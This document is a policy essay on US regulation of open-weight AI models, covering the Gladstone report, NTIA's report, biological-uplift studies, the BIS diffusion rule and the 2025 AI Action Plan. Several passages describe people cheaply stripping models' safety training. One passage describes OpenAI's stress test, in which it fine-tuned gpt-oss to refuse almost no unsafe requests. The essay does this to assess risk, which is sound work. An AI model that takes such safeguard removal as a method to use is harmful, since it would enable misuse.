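Four months before NTIA recommended monitoring, a report commissioned by the State Department urged much stronger measures. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, wrote it under a $250,000 federal contract. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) say in the report's executive summary, *Defense in Depth*, that they spent thirteen months on the work and spoke with more than two hundred people in governments, AI companies and elsewhere. According to the first page, the views are not the State Department's.

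Gladstone proposed a new agency to license the training and release of powerful models. It also advised the authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing publishing such models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was generally "a wonderful phenomenon" and that the company had looked hard for alternatives. The team was persuaded because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can never take the model back.

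NTIA accepted both of those facts. The two reports differ more on how to act under uncertainty. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before restricting anything. Harris and colleagues argued that severe, uncertain and irreversible risks call for a wide margin of safety, and that an ordinary policy process might be too slow.

They feared that a foreign power could steal the most advanced models from poorly protected American laboratories and use them against the United States. If the weights were published, it would not need to steal them. They proposed basing the rules on a measure called the AI breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train a model from scratch that equals the current best. Regulators would choose how much warning time they needed and set controls to preserve it. The summary gives the example of controls designed so that, even under worst-case assumptions, nobody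 could train an equivalent of GPT-4 in less than 18 months.

The breakout timeline is a target, unlike NTIA's runway, which officials observe and which ends whenever anyone publishes. The timeline assumes that the rival has to do its own training. If a company publishes the weights, the rival can skip the 18 months and download the model, which is why Gladstone's plan needed controls on publication.

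A ban on American releases needed chip controls even more, because it would not prevent a foreign developer from training and publishing an equally capable model. In its full report, as quoted by TIME, Gladstone wrote that regulating the spread of advanced chips might be the "most important requirement" for long-term safety. Gladstone also wanted allies to join a common system of controls on the AI supply chain. This addressed the replacement effect more completely than NTIA did, since chip controls could delay the rival's own model. But Gladstone conceded that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, and that chip controls might eventually become impractical. It also recognized that too much regulation could strengthen foreign chip industries.

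Critics doubted that a national ban would hold. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sympathized with the worry about open models but doubted that American law could reach far enough. In comments to TIME, he asked whether open-source developers would leave for Europe.

Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, agreed with much of the report's diagnosis and supported the idea of licensing. He also shared NTIA's view of China at the time, writing that it got almost all its AI abilities from the United States through spying, imitation, training on American models and downloading open ones. But he objected to the report's sample thresholds, which would have imposed strict duties on models trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and treated those above 10<sup>25</sup> as too dangerous to develop. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>,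 already exceeded the higher threshold. Mowshowitz expected such low limits to seriously harm American competitiveness and drive development abroad, though mostly to Britain and other friendly countries rather than China.

One of Gladstone's authors replied that the numbers only illustrated how a regulator might calculate consistent limits. That addresses the complaint about those particular figures, but any real rule would still need a number. Mowshowitz thought that a ban on publishing weights should start no lower than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and would more likely have to start at 10<sup>26</sup>, the level at which Biden's order required developers to report. He expected models as good as GPT-4 to become generally available soon and saw no practical way to prevent that for long.

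## The 2024 Commerce report on biological weapons

NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before the government restricted any weights, and it found very little such evidence for biological weapons. It wrote that no model of the time, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information already on the Internet did. It thought future models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected weapons-related data, or made them much better at multi-step reasoning.

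Biology is also a field in which withholding a model might still buy substantial time, so much depends on how good NTIA's evidence was.

### One experiment, cited three times

The only endnote to NTIA's sentence about uplift names a possible exception, AlphaFold, which is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The endnote cites no study to support the sentence, and NTIA did not explain how AlphaFold might help someone make a weapon.

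The notes to the surrounding passage include only one experiment on uplift, and NTIA cited it three times for other points. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the think tank RAND, tested whether language models made an attack easier to plan. According to RAND's newsletter *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), teams of experts played malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack, some with only the Internet and others with a language model as well.

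There were 15 teams, and the difference in how workable their plans were had a p-value of 0.64, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). If the models had made no difference, chance alone would have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. With so few teams, either a useless model or a moderately useful one could easily give this result. Four months before NTIA's report, Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the result "should not be considered conclusive".

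RAND concluded only that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change" the risk of an attack. Those models dated from the summer of 2023 and were a year old when NTIA published. NTIA extended the conclusion to every current model, although it conceded on the same page that earlier tests might not have covered all the open ones. It also said it was unclear how the weapons-related information available from open models compared with what people could find through a search engine. These more cautious statements fit the evidence better than the flat claim of no uplift.

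The other notes cite definitions, public comments, announcements of biological models, and papers on related subjects. None of these sources measured whether a model helped a person make or plan anything.

### Access, distribution and laboratory work

NTIA saw two ways published weights could add to the danger. The first was easier access, because people who could never build an advanced model could download one, remove its safeguards and train it further on specialized data. Removing the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 cost researchers less than $200, according to a paper NTIA cited.

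NTIA had a separate worry about biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or DNA. These tools can generate something new, whereas language models mostly pass on existing information. Even if a developer leaves a dangerous ability out of an open model, other people can add it later. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that less than a month after the DNA model Evo was released, someone had fine-tuned it on data about a class of viruses that infect humans.

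The second route was untraceable distribution. Someone who has altered a model can share it, along with instructions for misusing it, without the original developer ever knowing.

NTIA also had reasons to doubt that easier access to information would lead to many more weapons. Producing an agent takes skill, equipment and materials, and may be harder than knowing how to design one. Few people have a motive to try, and the law forbids it. NTIA also did not know how much easier it would be to adapt an open model than to jailbreak a closed one. If jailbreaking is easy, keeping the weights private offers less protection.

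### The decision table

The appendix to NTIA's report covers only the risk that models will let more people, in smaller teams, make a biological weapon, which would increase the chance of a domestic attack. It does not cover the risk that skilled scientists might invent a more potent weapon.

Officials would start with how much training a person needs to make a given weapon with a model's help and how tightly the government controls the materials. They would then look up the possible responses in a table.

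| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or Internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
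| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting certain classes of open weights and access to closed models. "Materials" means restricting access to particular materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on how customers train closed models through the developer's service. If a cell lists several measures, the responsible agency would choose among them.

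In NTIA's example, someone with a specialized master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon from legally unrestricted materials sold by a specialty supplier. The government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it requires buyers and sellers of the materials to have licenses, the case moves to the bottom row of the table, where the entry for a master's degree is "do nothing", so the weights can stay public.

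Heavy regulation of the materials is not enough for an average person or a hobbyist, and restricting models is the only measure left in those two columns. NTIA did not explain why heavy regulation is enough for trained people but not for untrained ones. The likely reason is that there are far more untrained people, and if all of them could make a weapon, some would get around the licensing. NTIA also did not explain why it dropped controls on fine-tuning from this row.

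### What the table leaves out

The table's rows and columns leave out NTIA's own test of marginal risk, which compares a new release with weights people can already download. NTIA wanted evaluators to test leading open and closed models and judge how much extra help those models gave, but the table leads to the same response whether a model is the first with an ability or the fifth.

The omission matters most in the bottom row. Suppose a hobbyist could make a weapon with help from a new American model, and the materials are already heavily regulated. If a Chinese developer has published an equally capable model, withholding the American one would not delay the hobbyist, and the table lists no other response.

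Controls on materials do not have this weakness, because they work regardless of whose model the attacker uses. One such control is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which the 2025 AI Action Plan also supported.

Officials could fix the table by applying it to both the best model already online and the planned release. Withholding the new model prevents a real change if the online model helps only people with doctorates and the new one would help hobbyists, but it achieves nothing if both models belong in the same column. Officials would also need to forecast when a foreign developer will publish a model that helps hobbyists.

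NTIA left the real tables to specialists, but any table built on the same two questions would have the same gap.

### Uplift since 2024

In July 2025, a year after NTIA's report, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defines a High model as one that can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May with Claude Opus 4. Neither company had shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model, but their decisions were the kind of early warning that NTIA had hoped to get from closed models.

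The largest laboratory trial took place that summer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had only the Internet, and the others also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the Internet alone.

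This fits NTIA's doubts about laboratory skill, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the Internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. In a pooled analysis added afterward, the researchers estimated the advantage on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

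The models' mistakes explain part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported what researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had learned from the participants' chats and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as passing a planning step that they could do entirely on a computer. Only 12 of them then succeeded at that task in the laboratory, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their final attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%, about twice what the earlier count implied. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial might find more uplift.

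Models already help novices a great deal with biology work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) studied novices, including 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with technical backgrounds. On eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the Internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review. The review adds that people with some university biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, officials using NTIA's table should pay particular attention to its middle columns.

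Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a larger study of attack planning. They had 527 non-experts write plans, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which writers had used a model. The model, which Amazon had not yet released, gave no material uplift in biology. It did give material uplift for radiological weapons, so Amazon retrained it and strengthened its content filters until it no longer exceeded the threshold. To count as material, uplift had to raise scores significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan, so a smaller benefit in biology would not have counted. Amazon's fixes would also be less effective if the company published the weights, since users could undo the retraining and run the model without the filters.

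*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes studies by the developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

NTIA's claim of no uplift over the Internet no longer holds for biology done at a computer. For laboratory work, Hong and colleagues did not find a large effect, but they tested models that are now more than a year old. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, so their trial did not test how hard those are to obtain. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak caution against relying on attackers' inexperience as a defense at all, because they believe the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

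### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker could not train such a model from scratch but had technical experts and at least a million dollars' worth of computing.

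They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. They then trained it to be better at biology and web search. Finally, they compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led that one by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the High level. gpt-oss usually outscored the Chinese models, though often only slightly. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On long written answers, its differences from all three Chinese models were too small to distinguish from noise. It was clearly ahead only on a new test of troubleshooting. In separate tests with SecureBio, it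 averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's model with web access.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the Chinese models the same extra training, so those models' worst-case scores are probably higher than the comparison suggests. The researchers also checked whether reducing biological data in training could serve as a safeguard. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of such data for gpt-oss, but the model performed about as well in biology as a similar one trained without the reduction.

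OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the two questions behind the release: whether an attacker could raise the model to the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. The company's safety advisers concluded that even strong fine-tuning did not bring the model to High. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. OpenAI had an interest in these answers because it wanted to publish the model, but SecureBio's results were also close.

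This evidence suggests that withholding gpt-oss would have bought little or no time on most of the abilities tested. The possible exception is troubleshooting, where withholding it would have bought time until another open model caught up. A company had thus made the comparison that NTIA left out of its table, using Chinese releases as the baseline.

### A baseline that rises with each release

The gpt-oss study has the same weakness as NTIA's marginal-risk test, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledged. They wrote that a series of open-weight releases could reach high or critical levels of danger even if no single release was a clear jump, and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

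Competition between countries makes this more likely. Suppose experts rate models' biological ability from 0 to 100 and consider 80 dangerous. The best Chinese open-weight model scores 60. An American company publishes one that scores 64 and argues that four points are too few to matter. A Chinese developer learns from it and reaches 68, and an American competitor replies with 72. Two more releases bring open models to 80, and each developer can truthfully say it added only four points. If the American weights helped the Chinese developer reach 68, the baseline American companies use for their next release also includes the effects of their earlier ones.

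A fixed limit would prevent this for anyone who accepts it. OpenAI set such a limit in its first question, which was whether gpt-oss could reach the High level, regardless of how it compared with its rivals. But a limit that only American developers observe works only until someone else crosses it. If they refused to publish any model that scored 80, and a Chinese developer published one six months after the first American model would have appeared, the limit would have delayed such a release by six months. After that, an American model with the same score would add no marginal risk, but the limit would still forbid its release. The government would then have to decide whether to keep the limit.

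A comparison made at release can also become outdated. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that later fine-tuning can weaken an open model's protections, and that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains easy to jailbreak. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the leading closed ones, for which no earlier model provides a baseline.

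## The January 2025 export rule that controlled closed weights and exempted open ones

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, during the Biden administration's last week in office. The rule required a license to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted any weights that a developer had published. Most of its 41 pages dealt with advanced chips.

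When BIS exempted open weights, it cited NTIA's report and repeated NTIA's promise that the government would keep monitoring them. BIS also decided what should happen to an American restriction once someone else publishes an equally good model, which NTIA had left open.

### Which models needed a license

The requirement covered closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, about the level at which Biden's 2023 order had made developers report to the government. BIS used computing power as a stand-in for ability because, for a given design, models trained with more of it generally perform better. For a simple network, the total is roughly:

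operations = 6 × number of weights × amount of training data

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 40 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so its developer would need a license to export the model.

BIS also tried to stop developers from staying under the threshold through distillation. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from one other closed model, the developer had to add that model's training operations to its own. A company that used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to copy a closed model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> would therefore exceed the threshold, though it could still avoid the control by publishing the copy.

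BIS thought controls below the threshold would be useless, because companies already stored such weights around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models, those above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. One of BIS's examples was a model trained on biological sequences that could give non-experts laboratory protocols and help them fix mistakes. NTIA had found no such effect in the models of 2024, but BIS was forecasting what later models would do, based on assessments by the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security.

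Companies based in the United States or 18 allied economies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could hold the weights without a license if they met security conditions, but they could not keep the weights in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS would presume denial for most other applicants, because a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model's full capabilities. The rule also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. It put no new limits on using a model through its developer's service.

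### Why BIS exempted published weights

In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the exemption applied to no known model that the threshold would otherwise have covered. BIS also judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, because open developers had used less computing power and closed developers had private methods that got more ability out of the same amount.

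BIS listed much the same benefits of open weights as NTIA had, and added that small companies use them to build products that the leading developers lack the expertise to make, such as translation software for particular languages. It found that the benefits of unlicensed publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". It limited this finding to "for now" and estimated neither the benefits nor the risks.

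An American developer would have needed a license to send its weights to a company in Poland, which was not among the 18 allies, and BIS would probably have refused. Under the exemption, the same developer could have posted the weights online for everyone, including the terrorists BIS was worried about. Few companies would give away such an expensive product just to avoid a license, but some developers publish their best models as a strategy, and the rule would not have stopped them even if those models were above the threshold.

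BIS did not estimate how much time a license requirement for American open weights might buy. It expected foreign sources to keep offering increasingly powerful models, which would make controls on anything behind the leading models ineffective. BIS designed the rule to account for this replacement effect.

### How a foreign release could end an American control

According to the rule's introduction, a closed model would need no license if the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department determined that it was less powerful than the best open-weight model. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when they could download a better open one for free.

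The binding text uses a different test, based on computing power. It exempts a closed model if training it took fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model with the most efficient published training methods. Matching means performing equally well on a combination of widely used benchmarks.

An invented sequence of releases shows how this would work:

| Month | Event | Operations needed to match the best open model | Closed models that need a license |
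|---|---|---|---|
| March | An American company finishes closed model A, using 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | A |
| June | Another American company finishes closed model B, using 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | A and B |
| September | A Chinese developer publishes a model better than A | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | B |
| December | A Chinese developer publishes a model better than B | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | None |

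The September release ends the control on A after six months, and the December release does the same for B, even though neither American company has done anything to its model. An American open-weight release would have had the same effect, since the clause applies regardless of who published the open model.

The result changes if the Chinese developer trains its model with little compute and publishes the method. Suppose in September anyone using this method could match the new model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The clause would then exempt closed models below 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which never needed a license. Model A would stay controlled even though anyone could download a better model. This could easily have happened, because Chinese laboratories are short of chips and have good reason to look for such methods.

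If the developer published the weights but kept the method secret, officials would have to base their estimate on older and less efficient methods. The number might then be 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> after all, and A would be free of the controls. Under the binding text, the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so A would apparently remain free of them even if the developer revealed its method a month later.

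The clause could also exempt closed models that were better than any open one. BIS believed that closed developers had better methods than the published ones. With such methods, an American company might use 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model far better than the Chinese release in September. The model would be exempt because its training used fewer than 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

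Companies would have had to follow the binding text. They could classify their own models using government guidance or ask BIS for a ruling. The rule was also inconsistent about how much further companies could train an open model and keep the result private without a license. The limit is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the introduction and 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in the binding text.

Even with these flaws, the clause dealt with the problem of a fixed limit that outlasts a foreign release, because BIS decided in advance that its control should lapse. The drawback is that the government would have given up control over one closed model after another as open models improved, however dangerous the closed models' abilities. A combined benchmark score would also hide any field, such as biology, in which the open model was still well behind.

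### Published information and free speech

Export law generally does not cover information that is already public. According to a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 export directive to Anthropic, section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes widely distributed software. Sanctions law has a similar exception for existing "informational materials", and the essay traces both to First Amendment values of free access to information.

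The exemption for open weights also has a practical reason. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* links it to the fact that nobody can contain the weights after publication. But that reason covers only weights already online, and the government could require a license before the first upload.

BIS could try to write such a requirement by amending section 734.7, which is a regulation, not an act of Congress. The export control statute exempts BIS from having to seek public comment first, as the agency noted when it issued the diffusion rule. The Constitution would be a greater obstacle than the rulemaking process.

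EFF, an online civil liberties group, challenged export controls on encryption software in the 1990s and helped establish the principle that "code is speech". It argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. By its account, courts in the encryption cases recognized that software carries ideas and technical knowledge, and that the government was overreaching when it tried to keep developers from sharing security improvements with the public. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, claiming that courts have consistently protected code as expression and that a ban on publishing it would face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. NTIA had been more careful, writing only that some courts had treated source code as protected expression.

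The argument is weaker for weights than for source code. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, whereas a file of weights contains billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. A government lawyer could compare posting weights to handing out a machine. The export regulations already treat encryption software similarly, controlling it for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value. But researchers do learn from weights by studying how a model works, and some developers publish them for that purpose.

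A general ban above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would probably be harder to defend in court than the ability-based restriction NTIA had considered, because it would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones. A lawsuit over either would take time, and if a judge suspended the restriction until the case ended, a rule meant to delay rivals by three months might not delay them at all.

### Rescission in May 2025

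The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies were due to start complying. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights. The administration objected that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Chip makers and allied governments had also protested, mostly because the rule divided the world into tiers with different access to chips.

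Neither objection concerned open weights, and the change made no practical difference to developers who publish them. It removed the control on closed weights, along with the clause that would have ended that control after a foreign release. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how long the control would have lasted or how officials would have compared closed and open models.

The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. BIS formally deleted it in November 2026.

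### Gaining time through chips

The diffusion rule had also tried to gain time by limiting access to chips. Data center operators in most countries outside the allied group could apply for approved status, which came with a quota of computing power. BIS set the quotas so that an operator's largest cluster would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind what the most advanced models required. Each company's quota in a given country was to rise from the equivalent of about 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. The delay was supposed to let the government understand the risks of each generation, and let developers work on safety measures, before the most advanced weights and the largest clusters spread around the world.

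A one-year lead in chips may not produce a one-year lead in AI capability, because a laboratory with better methods needs fewer chips. Chip controls can still delay the release of a foreign model that would replace a withheld American one, and they raise no free speech questions.

The Trump administration kept the emphasis on chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three documents that BIS issued with the rescission, none of them about weights. They cover chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and China's own advanced chips.

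Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centers outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also deleted the control on weights, is meant to stop this. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS wants to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies. It also added a separate license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher risk of diversion.

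*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, at one data center or a group of linked ones. That is about 760 H100s, which would need roughly ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. A Chinese company therefore could not train a leading model with the computing power it can use at any one site without a license. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

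The rule could slow open-weight releases considerably. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That implies a current gap of about six months, so if each gap doubles, Moonshot's next model would arrive six months late and the one after it a year late.

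Those figures depend on a complete loss of access, but BIS may grant some licenses. Moonshot could also find other chips, or put more work into each model and release larger improvements less often. If a Chinese competitor with more chips of its own published first, delaying Moonshot would not delay open-weight models in general.

The time the chip rule gains also depends on American releases. Suppose the rule delays the Chinese release in the earlier example from October to the following April. Withholding the American model would then buy nine months instead of three. But if the American company still publishes in July, the public gets the ability on the same day as before, and the chip rule gains no time against criminals or terrorists. The rule could still slow the Chinese developer's later models, though less than it otherwise would, because the developer could build on the American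 weights, as NTIA had feared.

Since May 2025, American export policy has restricted chips but not model weights, apart from the directive to Anthropic. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. An article in Just Security accepts that controls may buy time and supports them for chip-making equipment. But it doubts that they can determine which country leads in AI while developers everywhere share and adapt open-weight models.

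## The 2025 AI Action Plan's case for American open models

In its 2024 report, NTIA assumed that many American open-weight models were better than most of those made in other countries. That became hard to defend in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before answering. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's closed model o1. It had built R1 on a base model it trained itself, so it did not need American weights as a starting point. No American company had published the weights of a model that reasoned as well, and withholding the weights of a similar model after R1's release would have delayed rivals little, if at all.

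DeepSeek released R1 in the week Trump returned to office, and US stocks fell the following Monday. Meyer (2025) reported that DeepSeek's progress wiped more than $1 trillion off their value and seemed to have surprised the administration as much as investors. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, according to The Hill, but also thought cheaper AI could be "very much a positive development".

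David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, took DeepSeek's R1 as a lesson about national restraint. Quartz quoted him as saying that Biden's 2023 order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But the order had not stopped anyone from publishing weights, and its main burden on developers was a duty to report to the government. R1 was weak evidence about the effects of that duty, but much stronger evidence against the restriction on weights that NTIA had considered and decided not to recommend.

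Lawmakers and technology companies called for stronger chip export controls to slow China down, the law firm Mintz reported in *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025). Mintz was unsure whether the administration would keep to its hands-off approach. White House officials were then drafting the AI action plan that Trump had ordered. The final plan recommended both tighter enforcement of chip controls and support for American open models.

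### The passage on open models

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its 103 recommendations cover subjects from electricity grids to job training. The passage on open models, included in AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has eight sentences and five recommended actions.

In the AI Action Plan, the White House gave three practical reasons to value open models. Start-ups can use them flexibly without depending on a closed-model provider that might raise prices or retire the version they use. Businesses and governments can use them with sensitive data they cannot send to an outside company. Academic researchers need them for rigorous experiments, which often require access to a model's weights and training data. The last reason supports fully open models better than most open-weight ones, because developers who publish weights usually keep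 the training data private.

The White House wanted the United States to have "leading open models founded on American values". It said that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research, and that they therefore have "geostrategic value".

The plan does not explain how a standard would turn into national power. Presumably, people who build on an American model write software for it, train their staff to use it and tend to choose its successor, and American companies can sell them chips and cloud services. But the United States would gain little hold over any particular user. A foreign ministry that runs an American model on its own servers keeps the model even if relations with Washington break down. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, promoted this independence at a 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers, where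 he linked open models to sovereignty, privacy and customization, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Users can also switch to a rival by downloading a different file, so an American standard would probably last only as long as American models stayed competitive.

The AI Action Plan ends the passage by stating that the choice between an open and a closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer" and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. That position is hard to reconcile with either a ban on publication or a duty to publish. The word "fundamentally" may leave room for exceptions, but the White House named none.

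The first recommended action was to improve the market for computing power. A company that needs thousands of chips must often sign a long contract with one of the largest cloud providers, and most academics and many start-ups cannot afford such contracts. The White House proposed spot and forward markets like those for oil or grain. A start-up that needed 2,000 chips for six weeks next spring could then book those six weeks at a price fixed today, instead of renting the chips for a year. As of August 27, 2026, the Wilson Center had found no federal market of this kind. That month, however, Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to create platforms for financing computing power.

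Two more actions concerned the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The White House wanted technology companies to contribute more and a permanent organization to run the program. This work has gone better. According to the Wilson Center, the program has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, using resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors.

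The remaining actions were to publish a new federal strategy for AI research and to have NTIA hold meetings to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. NTIA, which had recommended monitoring open models a year earlier, was now asked to promote them. It is unclear whether NTIA has held any of these meetings.

The passage changed the government's stated attitude toward open models more than it changed developers' incentives. None of the five actions pays anyone to train an open model or rewards a company for publishing one, and cheaper computing power would help developers of closed models just as much.

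### China and the missing estimate of delay

The recommendation just before the passage on open models is for CAISI to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The passage itself doesn't mention China, but the recommendation, together with the phrase about American values, suggests a worry that countries that adopt Chinese models will also import Chinese censorship.

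Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) interpreted the plan's support for open models as a challenge to China's lead in them. It noted that Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models already underpinned much academic research and commercial use. It also said American companies had kept their technology closed. That overlooks Meta's Llama models, but the strongest open models by mid-2025 were Chinese.

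China's government was also backing open models. Takshashila Institution's *Open Source AI Becomes a Strategic Priority* (2025) observed that the American and Chinese action plans, published within a week of each other, both featured open models prominently. Because both governments were encouraging releases, neither had much reason to expect the other to hold back.

The White House treated China's strength in open models as a reason for American companies to publish more, whereas NTIA had treated foreign releases as a reason an American restriction might fail. In the earlier example, stopping the American release in July keeps the ability off the open internet for three months, but from October, developers who want a model that good have only a Chinese one to build on. The White House's case included the loss of those developers but not the three-month delay.

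The plan's argument is strongest when the United States and China are nearly level and users can quickly find a substitute. It is much weaker for an ability that Chinese developers will need another two years to match, because foreign users without access to the new American model would have no Chinese equivalent. The plan does not distinguish between these cases.

The White House did want to slow China in other ways. It recommended using location checks to find out whether advanced chips had reached countries of concern, watching for smuggling through third countries, and extending export controls to the components of chip-making machines. It said the government should consider tariffs if allies supplied what American companies were barred from exporting. It also proposed exporting packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. The Commerce Department had received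 78 applications by late August 2026, according to the Wilson Center, but had not publicly named any priority packages.

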